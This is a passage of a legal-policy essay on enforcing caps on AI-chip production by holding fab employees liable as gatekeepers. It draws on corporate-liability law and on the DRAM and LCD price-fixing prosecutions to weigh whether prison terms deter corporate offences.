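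Laby (2006), in *Differentiating Gatekeepers*, argued that even among professionals, independent gatekeepers do better than those whose job is to promote the client's ends. An auditor is supposed to be neutral, and American rules make audit partners rotate off a client so that they don't grow too trusting. A lawyer takes the client's side, and Laby draws on psychology to argue that this biases the lawyer's judgement without the lawyer noticing. Vague rules make this bias worse by leaving room for a convenient reading. Whether a chip with a faulty corner counts as working is open to such a reading, and the engineer who decides depends on the fab for a salary.

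The best-documented employees in this position are in-house lawyers. *Inside Lawyers* (Kim, 2016) describes the pressure on them to obey the boss, share the company's goals and fit in with the team. Its main example is General Motors, whose faulty ignition switch could stall a car and disable its airbags. A compensation programme had linked 124 deaths to the switch by October 2015. The company's lawyers knew by 2005 that one of the models stalled while moving, and in 2010 outside lawyers warned them that doing nothing could look like "egregious conduct". Under company policy, they were supposed to take serious safety problems to the general counsel, but none of them raised a possible recall with him until December 2013.

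Kim would have a committee of independent directors oversee the legal department, protect lawyers who report, and limit how much company stock they receive. Another law professor, Lawrence Hamermesh, objected that managers would stop confiding in a lawyer they saw as a police officer. Kim replies that this is speculation, and that greater willingness to stop serious wrongdoing would outweigh some lost conversation. The objection seems even weaker for a yield engineer, whose information comes mostly from test machines. A fab could adapt all three reforms by having its yield and software staff report to someone outside production, protecting them from dismissal if they report fraud, and giving them no bonus for output.

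In-house lawyers may be of some use as gatekeepers. Kim (2021), in *Do Lawyers Make Good Gatekeepers?*, judged the evidence mixed, but on balance found general counsel willing to stop clearly illegal conduct while tolerating a good deal of aggressive conduct. Most chip engineers, unlike lawyers, have no licence to protect and no professional code to point to, so they would probably be less willing to step in.

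### Six people who could refuse

The table and the judgements that follow it are again inferences, since no fab has operated under a cap.

| Role | What the person sees | What the person can refuse | What refusing risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production planner | Orders, wafer starts, the product code on each batch | To release batches that have no declared order | Reassignment or dismissal |
| Yield engineer | Test results, defect counts, yields on similar chips | To change the pass mark or approve the yield figures | A lost bonus, a reputation for being difficult |
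| Factory-software administrator | Deleted or relabelled batches, and who changed them | To alter records or give others the power to | Dismissal |
| Packaging manager | Chips, memory and bases used, and the failure rate | To assemble or ship unregistered units | Dismissal, or a lost customer at an outside plant |
| Toolmaker's service engineer | Machine logs, including wafers processed | Repairs, spare parts and software updates | A complaint from a major customer, a breach of confidentiality |
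| Officer who signs the declaration | Mostly summaries that other people prepare | To sign | A senior job and its bonus |

The yield engineer probably has the best view of false scrap. In the simplest model of chip manufacturing, defects land on the wafer at random, and the yield is

*Y* = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the area of the chip and *D* is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A true yield of 80 percent means that *A* × *D* is 0.22, while a declared yield of 70 percent implies 0.36. The declaration would therefore imply about 60 percent more defects than the line really has. The fab inspects wafers for defects as it makes them, so an engineer can notice a gap of that size at almost no extra cost. Stopping the fraud is another matter. A manager can take the false figure from a more obliging colleague, or change it after the engineer has sent it upstairs.

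The production planner is even easier to bypass, as the calculation with eight planners suggests, and may not know what the fab has declared. A planner who sees a batch with an odd product code could reasonably assume it was an engineering trial.

Software administrators are few and can be hard to bypass, but they are also the people best able to hide a run. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, an article about employers who check workers' immigration status, argues that the skills that let gatekeepers monitor wrongdoing also help them evade oversight. It suggests giving other private parties, such as informants, an incentive to watch the gatekeepers. In a fab, part of the answer could be software that sends inspectors a copy of every change as it happens. An administrator under pressure to delete a batch could then truthfully say that deleting it would be useless.

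A packaging manager could refuse to assemble any chip without a registered number. This takes little judgement, and tracking the stock of expensive memory provides a second check. But TSMC packages many of the chips it makes, so the manager may answer to the same executives who ordered the undeclared wafers. An outside packaging company would be better placed to refuse, though the fab could look for a less careful one.

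A fab couldn't get around the toolmaker's service engineer by switching suppliers, because its most advanced lithography machines need regular maintenance and ASML is their only maker. This is an advantage over a compliance firm that the fab picks for itself. Eckstein and Shapira, who study outside compliance firms, observe that the executives who hire these firms don't necessarily want them to get in the way.

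A visiting service engineer is poorly placed to notice a secret run. In a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month, 5,000 extra wafers in a year would raise the load on the machines by about 4 percent, which would not stand out to anyone who couldn't compare it with the fab's declaration. Requiring ASML to send usage figures to the inspectors would make more sense than threatening the engineer with prison. The fab can't fire ASML, and the company could compare figures across many machines.

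The signing officer usually knows the least of the six but has the firmest veto, because the law can bar a fab from shipping AI chips without a signed declaration. The company could replace an officer who refused to sign, but that would become risky if the law required the company to report the change and allowed inspectors to interview the departing officer.

### Intent, knowledge and failure to prevent

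A law that punished only people who intended to break the cap would apply to the vice-president and probably few others. The administrator who deleted the batches, for example, may have intended only to keep a job. Such a law would lead to few wrongful convictions, but it would hardly be gatekeeper liability.

If *knowledge* were enough, the administrator would be guilty if they realised what the deletions were for and made them anyway. Prosecutors generally rely on intent or knowledge when they charge individuals with corporate fraud, as they did with Volkswagen's engineers. American courts also treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. But a prosecutor still has to show the person's state of mind, which is hard if the company has kept the signing officer ignorant.

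A *failure to prevent* offence removes that problem. American food and drug law has punished company officers on this basis since *United States v. Dotterweich*, which the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four in 1943. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabelled or below the required strength. The jury convicted Dotterweich but not the company, and the prosecution did not have to prove that he knew about those shipments. The Court reasoned that the public couldn't protect itself from bad drugs, so the risk should fall on those with a responsible share in supplying them.

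*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. When they returned two months later, they still found evidence of rodents. Park said he had left the matter to dependable subordinates. The Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and he hadn't done so. An officer can raise the defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park's fine was $50 on each of five counts.

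Penalties have sometimes been heavier since then. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, two executives of an Iowa egg company each received three months in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. But a first offence of this kind is still a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison.

The *Park* rule fits Kraakman's theory fairly well, since it holds liable those who had the power to stop the offence. In a fab, the rule would reach the signing officer and the plant manager but usually not the yield engineer, who has no authority over the declaration. Its weakness is that it also covers honest error. If the true yield was 73 percent and the engineers reported 70 in good faith, the declaration is false and the officer had the authority to correct it. A law could allow a margin of a few points, but a cheat would then hide chips inside the margin. In a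 fab with 600,000 chip positions a month, three points is 18,000 chips.

The economic case for ignoring what a gatekeeper knew is stronger than it may sound. Ganuza and Gómez (2005), in *Should We Trust the Gatekeepers?*, modelled an auditor or lawyer who sometimes sees that a client is corrupt, and a court that can't tell afterwards whether the gatekeeper saw it. Take an invented case in which *x* hours of checking a week reduce the expected harm from a cheating fab to

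100 ÷ (1 + *x*)

measured in hours of a manager's time. A manager who knew that the fab was cheating should spend nine hours a week on checks. One who knew that it was honest should spend none, and one who put the chance of cheating at 4 percent should spend one hour. If the law asks for nine hours from those who knew and one hour from those who didn't, everyone who knew will say that they didn't.

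Ganuza and Gómez conclude that a general standard, which ignores what the gatekeeper saw, may be enough to make gatekeepers do their job. They want the law to focus on which checks a professional must carry out, rather than on whether a breach was deliberate or careless. That is good advice for deciding who pays damages, but it is less convincing for deciding who goes to prison. A manager who did the required checks but kept quiet about obvious fraud would be safe, while one who skipped checks in a fab with no fraud would have broken the rule.

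### What a signature could prove

Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, executives can be criminally liable for the financial reports they certify. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify that its reports fairly present the company's financial condition. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum rises to twenty years and $5 million. A separate section requires the same officers to certify that they have set up and evaluated internal controls.

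The early test of the criminal offence was discouraging. Prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, over an accounting fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five former HealthSouth finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified against him. Scrushy had certified the company's financial reports, but the jurors weren't sure he knew about the fraud, and they acquitted him on every count in 2005.

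A declaration of chip output could avoid some of this difficulty if the officer had to certify particular checks as well as the total. The officer might state that they had compared the yield with the defect counts, seen the count of destroyed chips, and asked the software administrator for a list of deleted batches. A witness or an email could show whether the officer had asked for the list. An officer who lied about asking would be guilty of a knowing falsehood, even if nobody could prove that they knew about the wafers. An officer who did ask would have made it harder for the vice-president to hide the run. This requirement is close to the duties that Ganuza and Gómez recommend, but only people who lie would face prison.

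Companies would probably respond as many did to Sarbanes-Oxley, by making junior managers sign certificates of their own. That could help, since a planner who has to sign may ask more questions, but it could also shift blame onto junior staff.

### Scapegoats, and engineers who leave

Records of a secret run would mostly carry the names of junior staff. An administrator's login would appear on the deletions and an engineer's initials on the yield report, while the vice-president who ordered the run might have done so only in conversation. A company seeking leniency could then easily blame the junior staff. The US Justice Department's 2015 Yates memo required companies to identify the individuals responsible for misconduct to earn credit for cooperating. Peregrine's *Corporate Gatekeepers* describes continuing anxiety about personal liability among executives and other gatekeepers in the years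 that followed. *Gatekeeper Liability*, by the Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC), objects to prosecuting in-house lawyers simply for representing their organisations.

The usual reply is that the law should pursue senior people, which makes the choice of standard important. A knowledge standard seems more lenient than a *Park*-style duty to prevent violations, but it is hardest on the people who handled the records, whereas the duty exempts anyone who lacked authority. It would probably be fairest to impose a modest penalty on senior officers who fail to prevent undeclared production, and to reserve long sentences for those who ordered it or knowingly lied to inspectors. Junior staff who falsified records on instruction could receive immunity for reporting it, which would also make them useful witnesses against their superiors.

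Another common objection is that engineers would leave for safer work. Hamdani's argument about prices applies to wages too. Suppose a liable employee would face an expected cost of $1 million if the fab were cheating, and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is. Under a strict rule, that employee would want an extra $50,000. An honest fab would have to pay an extra $50 million if it had a thousand liable staff, but $1 million if it had twenty. That is a good reason to keep the list of liable roles short. Under a knowledge standard, the extra pay should be much lower, because an honest engineer's main worry would be a wrongful conviction.

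Liability may lead more people to refuse to look for secret runs than to quit. Cunningham notes that auditors have long resisted taking responsibility for detecting fraud, partly because a profession that shows it can do a job becomes liable for doing it badly. A quality manager who would be answerable for the scrap count likewise has a strong reason to insist that counting scrap is someone else's job.

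Cunningham therefore proposes rewarding gatekeepers who do their job well. If refusing to delete the records would cost an administrator $300,000 in lost earnings, a public fund that paid the same amount would remove the main reason to delete them, and the threat of prison wouldn't need to be severe. The fund would need evidence that someone had asked for the deletion, since otherwise any administrator who lost a job could claim the money. The administrator would therefore have to report the request to the inspectors, and so become a whistleblower after all.

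## What happened when memory-chip and display executives were sent to prison?

American courts have already sent semiconductor executives to prison, though for fixing prices with rivals rather than for making too many chips. Over about ten years from 2003, prosecutors convicted nearly thirty people from companies that made computer memory and flat screens. The memory makers and the screen makers each had a cartel, a secret agreement among competitors to fix prices, rig bids or limit output. The screen cartel was still meeting when the first memory executives went to prison, so it gives some idea of how people in a neighbouring industry react to prison sentences.

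### Fixing the price of memory

Dynamic random access memory (DRAM) is a computer's working memory. According to charges filed in 2006, sales staff at competing memory makers conspired between April 1999 and June 2002 to control the DRAM prices they charged six American computer companies: Dell, Hewlett-Packard (HP), Compaq, IBM, Apple and Gateway. They met or telephoned each other, agreed on price levels, and sent their customers matching quotes. They also exchanged sales figures to check that no company had undercut the agreed prices.

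In November 2001, Compaq held an online auction to make its suppliers compete. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Executives Indicted for Their Roles in the Dram Price-fixing & Bid-Rigging* (2006), the indictment alleged that the suppliers agreed to stay out of the auction or bid deliberately high.

The conspiracy ended in June 2002, the month a grand jury demanded documents from the American memory maker Micron. Alfred Censullo, a regional sales manager there, withheld some of the documents and altered others. He pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and got six months of home detention. Of everyone in these cases, Censullo most resembles a test engineer who changes yield records, and he received the lightest sentence. Micron cooperated under the government's leniency programme, which offers immunity or a reduced penalty to the first cartel member to confess, and prosecutors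 never charged the company.

Four other companies pleaded guilty, and so did fifteen of their executives.

| Company | Company fine | Executives who admitted price fixing | Prison terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $300 million | 6 | 7 to 14 months |
| Hynix | $185 million | 4 | 5 to 8 months |
| Infineon | $160 million | 4 | 4 to 6 months |
| Elpida | $84 million | 1 | 7 months |

Each of the fifteen also agreed to a $250,000 fine, for a total of $3.75 million, about half a percent of what their companies paid. Their prison terms averaged roughly seven months, though the law at the time allowed up to three years. Il Ung Kim, a Samsung vice-president who admitted encouraging other employees to take part in the price fixing, received the longest term, fourteen months. No foreigner charged with price fixing in the United States had received a longer sentence.

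These penalties were light by the measure used for the fab with 5,000 extra wafers. For someone who would pay $2 million to avoid a year in prison, seven months and a $250,000 fine are equivalent to losing about $1.4 million. At a one-in-ten chance of conviction, the expected loss is $140,000, compared with $1 million for the five-year sentence in that example. A company could compensate fifty people for the risk at $140,000 each, or $7 million in total.

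Most of the convicted executives lived in South Korea or Germany. They agreed not to contest American jurisdiction, so prosecutors didn't need to extradite them. Samsung's settlement reportedly protected most of its staff from prosecution but left out seven people, including the six Samsung executives who pleaded guilty.

The seventh was Young Bae Rha, who ran sales and marketing for Samsung's memory division. By April 2007, the U.S. Department of Justice had charged eighteen people and convicted fifteen, including Censullo, and Kim's plea had yet to go before the court. Rha was at large, and the charges against him were still pending a year later.

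That left Gary Swanson, an American who had run memory sales at Hynix's US subsidiary. The government had obtained sixteen guilty pleas, and Swanson was the only DRAM defendant to face a jury. The jurors twice told the judge that they couldn't agree, and she declared a mistrial on 6 March 2008 (May 2008, *Mistrial Declared in DRAM Price Fixing Suit Against Executive*). Prosecutors dropped the case later that month (Ernst 2008, *No 2nd Trial For Exec In DRAM Price-Fixing Suit*).

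### Five years of crystal meetings

On 14 September 2001, executives of four Taiwanese makers of liquid crystal display (LCD) panels met in a Taipei hotel room. The companies were AU Optronics (AUO), Chunghwa Picture Tubes, Chi Mei and HannStar. The executives agreed to hold prices steady in October and try to raise them in November. The representative of AUO, which had formed through a merger that month, suggested inviting the two big Korean makers, and Samsung and LG attended a meeting a week later.

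The members called these gatherings crystal meetings and held more than sixty of them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, filed in the later appeal, explains how they worked. The companies took turns hosting. Each one named the price it wanted for every standard panel size, and the host wrote the figures on a whiteboard. If four companies wanted to add $5 and two wanted to add $3, the chairman would propose $5, and silence counted as agreement. Company presidents met separately, at first every quarter, to settle whatever their subordinates couldn't.

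Members also watched each other. If a customer said a rival was offering a lower price, the supplier could call the rival to check. At the October 2001 meeting, the others criticized two companies that had raised their prices only partway. The system seems to have worked, since by the members' own record the price of a 15-inch panel rose for eight consecutive months, by $60 in all.

AUO's president, Hsuan Bin Chen, and its executive vice-president, Hui Hsiung, attended several of the early meetings for senior executives, then sent subordinates with instructions to take notes and report back. Dozens of AUO employees eventually took part. Chen and Hsiung received scores of reports, which gave prosecutors a written record. A vice-president who orders extra wafers would try to avoid leaving such a record by giving the order in conversation.

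An informant exposed the cartel. In December 2006, the FBI searched the Houston office of AUO's American subsidiary while its branch manager was visiting HP, a customer the cartel had been overcharging. The manager told a colleague to start deleting contacts and emails, then realised the FBI probably had his computer already.

By then, the six companies had sold about $72 billion of panels at fixed prices. Roughly a third, by value, ended up in the United States.

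### Three years instead of ten

AUO was the only company in the display case that refused to plead guilty. LG paid $400 million, Chi Mei $220 million, Chunghwa $65 million and HannStar $30 million. At an eight-week trial in San Francisco in 2012, AUO's side denied any agreement on prices and maintained that the meetings had helped competition. The jury convicted AUO, its American subsidiary, Chen and Hsiung. It acquitted two other defendants and couldn't reach a verdict on Shiu Lung Leung, a senior manager in AUO's desktop display business. Four more people named in the indictment were fugitives.

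In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Sentencing Memorandum* (2012), prosecutors asked for a $1 billion fine on AUO and for ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for each of the two men. Ten years was the legal maximum, and the federal sentencing guidelines called for slightly more. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2012), a probation officer also recommended ten years for Chen, while his lawyers wanted a far shorter term, perhaps seven months.

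Judge Susan Illston sentenced both men to three years in prison and fined each $200,000. *Taiwan co. fined $500 million for LCD price fixing* (Elias, 2012) reported that she thought the evidence was overwhelming and had no doubt that they knew they were breaking the law. But she saw "relatively little personal motivation". In her view, they sincerely believed they were helping a troubled industry with too much capacity and falling prices, which set them apart from someone running a Ponzi scheme.

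Almost anyone convicted of hiding wafers for an employer could ask for the same leniency. A planner who releases an undeclared batch usually gains little personally, and a fab executive might believe that the company, or the country, needed the chips. Economists would see less reason for mercy, since a company that wants the offence committed will reward the employee for it. Judges are likely to keep treating loyalty as a mitigating factor, so sentences may be closer to three years even if the statute allows ten.

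Defendants who pleaded guilty received much shorter sentences. By the day of the AUO sentencing, twelve display executives had received a combined 4,871 days in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan-Based AU Optronics Corporation Sentenced to Pay $500 Million Criminal Fine*. Chen and Hsiung received three years each, which leaves an average of about nine months for the ten who pleaded guilty. Part of that gap reflects the two men's seniority. Even so, a junior participant could reasonably conclude that testifying was safer than standing trial beside the boss.

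A jury convicted Leung after a three-week retrial that began in November 2012, and he was sentenced to two years in prison and a $50,000 fine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Au Optronics Corporation Executive Sentenced for Role in LCD Price-Fixing Conspiracy* reported that thirteen of the twenty-two executives charged had been convicted.

Judge Illston fined AUO $500 million, half of what prosecutors wanted and equal to the largest antitrust fine an American court had imposed. AUO's lawyer said the company had only $80 million in cash, and that paying at once would lead lenders to call in $6.5 billion of loans and put it out of business. Prosecutors had counted about $3 billion in cash or its equivalent in the company's accounts. Illston let AUO pay in four instalments over a year. Coffee had imagined a company using the threat of collapse in this way.

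The fine was also smaller than it looks. The government's economist estimated that the cartel had overcharged for panels that reached the United States by more than $2 billion. AUO sold about a tenth of those panels, so its share of the overcharge would be about $200 million. By Becker's formula, a $500 million fine deters a $200 million gain only if the chance of being caught is at least

$200 million ÷ $500 million = 40 percent

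and that leaves out whatever AUO gained on panels sold elsewhere. Civil settlements and foreign penalties would lower the figure.

Prosecutors argued that prison would deter executives when fines did not. They quoted a senior executive who had once told an antitrust official that his company could take care of him if he was fined, but could do nothing if he lost his liberty. A company can't serve an executive's sentence for him, but it can protect his career afterwards if it regards him as loyal. Six months after his conviction, Chen was still vice-chairman of AUO's board. The company also employed people whom American prosecutors had indicted but couldn't reach, some of them in sales.

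An employer that keeps a convicted executive on the board also limits the damage to the executive's reputation, so under Segerson and Tietenberg's formula the prison sentence has to be longer to have the same effect. A law barring convicted executives from their old posts would prevent this practice.

### How American law reached meetings in Taipei

Chen and Hsiung went to prison while their appeal was pending. They argued mainly that American law didn't apply to meetings held in Taiwan. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument in July 2014 and issued an amended opinion in January 2015.

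The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, covers imports. Under a 1982 amendment, it covers other foreign trade only if the conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect inside the United States. Companies shipped about $638 million worth of panels straight to the United States. Another $23.5 billion worth reached American buyers inside laptops and monitors assembled abroad.

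Wolters Kluwer's *Convictions, $500 Million Fine Upheld in Price Fixing Case Against AU Optronics* explains that the appeals court found the direct shipments sufficient, so it didn't have to decide whether prosecutors had proved their case on the panels inside finished products. The court also didn't settle whether the Sherman Act can punish conduct that takes place wholly abroad. It held that the defendants had given up the right to challenge the trial judge's jury instruction on that point because they had accepted it at trial. The ruling is therefore a weaker precedent for punishing foreign conduct than the sentences suggest.

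The same distinction could matter for AI chips. A Taiwanese fab that sold undeclared chips to an American cloud company would be importing them into the United States. Selling them to a data centre in Asia would not be an import, and could affect Americans only through what the data centre did with the chips. The Sherman Act wouldn't cover either sale, because it punishes restraints on trade and undeclared production increases supply. A country that wanted to prosecute foreign fab staff would need a new law that stated how far it applied abroad, and would still have to get custody of the accused.

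Two other parts of the ruling help prosecutors. The court held that price fixing among competitors is illegal in itself, so the jury did not have to consider whether AUO's conduct was reasonable, as AUO had wanted because the conduct took place abroad. The court also upheld the $500 million fine, which was possible only because another statute allows a fine of up to twice the gain from the offence. It counted the gains of the whole cartel, though AUO argued that only its own should count. Under a similar rule for chips, a court could base the fab's fine on the designer's profits too, which would matter if the designer kept most of the profit.

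### Two cartels at the same time

| Date | Memory | Displays |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | Price fixing in its third year | First meeting in Taipei |
| June 2002 | Conspiracy ends, grand jury subpoenas Micron | Monthly meetings continue |
| July 2004 | Investigation and private lawsuits under way | An LG manager warns the others about the DRAM cases |
| December 2004 | Four Infineon executives plead guilty | Monthly meetings continue |
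| April 2005 | Infineon executives are in prison | During 2005, meetings shrink and move to tea houses |
| March 2006 | Hynix and Samsung executives accept prison terms | Group meetings have ended, but pairs of companies still meet |
| December 2006 | The president of Samsung's US chip subsidiary pleads guilty | FBI raids AUO's Houston office |

The display cartel ran for about 63 months, including the 24 months after the first memory executives pleaded guilty. Its members knew about the DRAM investigation. At a meeting Hsiung hosted on 21 July 2004, Stanley Park of LG reminded everyone of the cases against the memory makers and advised them to tighten security and avoid written messages that might leave traces.

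Congress had just raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to ten for offences from 22 June 2004 onwards. The display executives carried on after that date, which exposed them to the longer sentence. It is unclear whether anyone at the July meeting knew this. Chen and Hsiung each got three years, which the old law would also have allowed.

Samsung was the only company clearly in both cartels. It joined the display meetings in September 2001, while its memory salespeople were fixing DRAM prices, and it stayed in the display cartel after paying its $300 million DRAM fine in November 2005. Hitachi came closest to being a second, since it had helped found the memory maker Elpida and later settled civil claims over displays. The Taiwanese display makers had no part in the memory case, and AUO, which fought the display charges longest, had never previously had an executive in an American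 prison.

Prosecutors conceded that the DRAM investigation had made the display executives hide more carefully but "failed to deter them from their criminal conduct". They used this to argue for longer sentences, but also pointed out that courts had imposed fines of at least $100 million on cartel members twenty times without preventing cartels like this one. By their own account, neither large fines nor short prison terms had been enough. AUO and its rivals were still meeting in Taipei's cafes and karaoke bars in March 2006, when Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Samsung Executives Agree To Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006) that "[t]rue deterrence occurs when guilty individuals serve jail terms." The meetings continued for another eight months.

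This counts against short prison terms as a deterrent, but less than it might seem. For more than three of the cartel's five years, the only person sentenced in the DRAM case was Censullo, who served his sentence at home. The Infineon prison terms that followed were four to six months. No Asian executive agreed to go to prison until March 2006, so a Taiwanese manager could reasonably have thought the risk was remote.

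The display executives had also joined their cartel before any of this happened. Leaving it wouldn't have undone their past offenses, and only the first company to confess could expect immunity. The case is therefore better evidence of whether prison makes offenders stop than of whether it keeps people from starting. Executives elsewhere may have read about the Infineon sentences and refused to join a cartel, but there would be no record of a cartel that never formed. The same difficulty is central to the wider dispute over repeat offending.

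Fear of getting caught may also have made the cartel less effective. By early 2006, it had led the companies to switch from group meetings to talking in pairs. The fear came partly from rumours that Dell and HP had found out, as well as from the news about DRAM. The government's economist found that the companies' margin per panel was $53 higher while the group meetings continued than afterwards, on an average price of $205. Some of that drop could have other causes, such as new capacity. Still, a conspiracy is probably harder to run without proper meetings or notes. The equivalent in a fab would be a manager who no longer dared to keep a true count of the hidden wafers.

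The best evidence in favour of prison is how the cartel ended. The investigation appears to have begun when Samsung applied for leniency, according to vLex's *Judge Orders Record Penalties Against AU Optronics In Criminal Antitrust Case*. Samsung and its employees escaped prosecution as a result. If that account is right, the cartel member that confessed was the only one whose executives had already gone to prison.

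It isn't possible to say how much prison influenced Samsung's decision to take immunity. Samsung had also paid $300 million and would have looked much worse to a judge as a repeat offender. Immunity protected both the company and its staff, so either concern could have led Samsung to seek it. The episode suggests that penalties and leniency work together. Samsung stayed in the display cartel through three years of the DRAM investigation, and even after getting a criminal record of its own, but it eventually took the offer of immunity.

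### How hiding wafers differs from fixing prices

Price-fixing requires competitors to cooperate. The display cartel needed all six big makers, because customers would have gone to any that stayed out, and each member could betray the other five. Company leniency depends on rivals racing to confess first, so it would do little against a fab that exceeded its production cap without involving a competitor. Governments would have to create that race among the fab's own employees, or between the fab and its suppliers.

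The memory company would be the supplier to watch. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory were involved in the DRAM case (Hynix is now called SK Hynix), so they know how confessing affects what happens to a company. If one of them had shipped 360,000 stacks without declaring them, it might be very tempted by immunity for the first to report.

Outsiders' interests would also differ under a production cap. In a cartel, competitors fix prices together at their customers' expense, so Dell and HP had every reason to be suspicious, and an AUO employee warned colleagues in 2006 that Apple suspected its suppliers of sharing prices. But a buyer of undeclared chips gets supply the cap would have denied it and has no wish to complain. The commercial victim is a rival fab that kept to its quota and lost the sale. It would gladly report the cheat, but it sees far less of the cheat's business than a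 customer would, and TSMC's dominance means there are few such rivals.

Undeclared chip production would also involve different people. The convicted memory executives whose jobs the Justice Department listed were nearly all in sales or marketing, and nobody in the memory or display case went to prison for work done inside a factory. Salespeople who fix prices know what they are agreeing to, but many fab workers could handle undeclared wafers without knowing it, so fewer of them would be guilty and fewer could testify about who gave the orders.

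Fixing the price of a display panel doesn't physically change it, so the evidence in the price-fixing case consisted of meeting reports, emails and testimony from people who attended the meetings. That is why the branch manager's first thought was to delete records. Undeclared chip production, however, leaves physical traces that no one can delete, so inspectors who looked in the right place could probably prove it had happened.

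Proving who was responsible for undeclared production may be harder than it was for price-fixing at AUO. To coordinate prices, six companies had to tell each other, and then their own staff, what they had agreed. A vice-president hiding output inside one fab has far fewer people to tell. A yield figure that is off by three points also has several innocent explanations that a court will accept, whereas a hotel meeting to set prices has none.

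The display cartel gives a rough check on the assumption that each of the fab's fifty insiders had a 2 percent chance of reporting a scheme that lasted a year. Suppose that only a hundred people knew about the display cartel, which is modest given the dozens at AUO alone. If each of them had independently had a 2 percent chance of reporting in any year, the chance of the cartel surviving for five years would have been

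0.98⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 24,000

The cartel would have had even odds of surviving that long if each person had about a 0.14 percent chance of reporting it each year. One cartel is weak evidence, and its members presumably trusted each other more than strangers would. But at that rate, the chance that at least one of the fifty people in the fab reported within a year would be 7 percent instead of 64 percent. The overall chance of detection would be about 25 percent, and the break-even fine would be $11.8 billion instead of $4.2 billion.

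## Do prison terms deter corporate offences better than fines?

American prosecutors are confident that prison terms deter corporate offences better than fines. The Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*, which asked Congress for $245 million to run the Antitrust Division, calls prison terms "the strongest possible deterrent to antitrust crimes". In March 2026, Daniel Glad, the division's acting criminal chief, told a conference of cartel lawyers that a very rich company can treat even the largest fine as a cost of doing business, but that "prison changes behavior" (*Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote*). The footnote to that remark cites another official's observation that companies, unlike people, don't go to jail.

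They may be right, but neither document offers a study, and the research is much less certain than they are, partly because governments rarely change one penalty at a time. When Congress raised the maximum prison term for cartel offences from three years to ten in 2004, the same act raised the maximum company fine from $10 million to $100 million and cut the civil damages owed by companies that received leniency. Even if cartels had become much rarer after 2004, nobody could have said which change was responsible.

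### Sentences since 2004

Judges have made little use of the extra seven years. The average prison term in Antitrust Division cases was 8 months in the 1990s, 20 months in the 2000s, 18 months in the 2010s and 14 months from 2020 to 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *Average Prison (months)* (2025). Such terms are ordinary for white-collar crime. TRAC, which compiles federal court records, puts the average for all white-collar offences since 1986 at 19 months and the median at 6.

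The yearly figures jump around. Those below come from the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics FY 2015–2024*.

| Fiscal year | People charged | People sent to prison | Average term | Fines and penalties on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 66 | 12 | 402 days | $986 million |
| 2016 | 52 | 22 | 330 days | $453 million |
| 2017 | 27 | 30 | 262 days | $2,785 million |
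| 2018 | 28 | 21 | 285 days | $189 million |
| 2019 | 15 | 22 | 179 days | $255 million |
| 2020 | 22 | 7 | 449 days | $633 million |
| 2021 | 29 | 0 | none | $151 million |
| 2022 | 31 | 2 | 456 days | $1 million |
| 2023 | 22 | 21 | 447 days | $264 million |
| 2024 | 20 | 5 | 150 days | $10 million |

Over the ten years, courts sentenced 260 people and sent 142 of them (55 percent) to prison, for an average of about ten months. The Department of Justice's *Corporations & Individuals Charged* (2025) records that prosecutors charged 29 people and five companies in fiscal 2025. Courts imposed 13 prison sentences that year.

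Glad told the conference that the total number of prison days had risen by more than 1,200 percent in fiscal 2025, but the increase was mostly a recovery from one very lenient year. In 2024, five people served an average of 150 days, or 750 days in total, so the 2025 total must have been about 9,750 days or a little more. The 2023 total was 9,387 days, from 21 people averaging 447 days each. One recent eleven-year sentence, in a case about a violent conspiracy on the Texas border, would account for some 4,000 of the 2025 days if it fell in that fiscal year.

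Averages like these would give a fab executive a better idea of the punishment they might face under a production-cap law than the maximum penalty would. But the averages don't show whether anyone was deterred, because a rise in prison days could result from tougher judges, better detectives or more cartels.

### Do punished companies offend again?

Criminologists distinguish specific deterrence, which discourages the punished offender from offending again, from general deterrence, which discourages everyone else. A production cap would depend mainly on general deterrence. But much of the argument about prison and cartels has been about whether punished offenders reoffend, because repeat offences are easier to count than offences that never happened.

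Three senior Justice Department officials made the boldest claim, that prison terms imposed since 1999 had ended recidivism among cartel offenders. In *Recidivism Eliminated*, Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2011) searched the department's records from 23 July 1999, when an American court first imprisoned a foreigner for taking part in an international cartel. He was a Swiss employee of Hoffmann-La Roche, which had fixed the price of vitamins, and he got four months. The officials found that no company or individual convicted after that date, and nobody granted leniency, had gone on to join another cartel prosecuted in the United States. Between that date and 2011, American courts imprisoned 47 foreigners and 102 US citizens for cartel offences.

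They were answering Connor (2010), a Purdue University economist who had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In *Recidivism Revealed*, he collected 648 international cartels that authorities or private plaintiffs had uncovered between 1990 and 2009. He counted 389 repeat offenders, or 18.4 percent of the companies whose names were public. These companies had joined four cartels each on average, though most had joined only two. Connor thought repeat offending was growing and existing penalties were failing.

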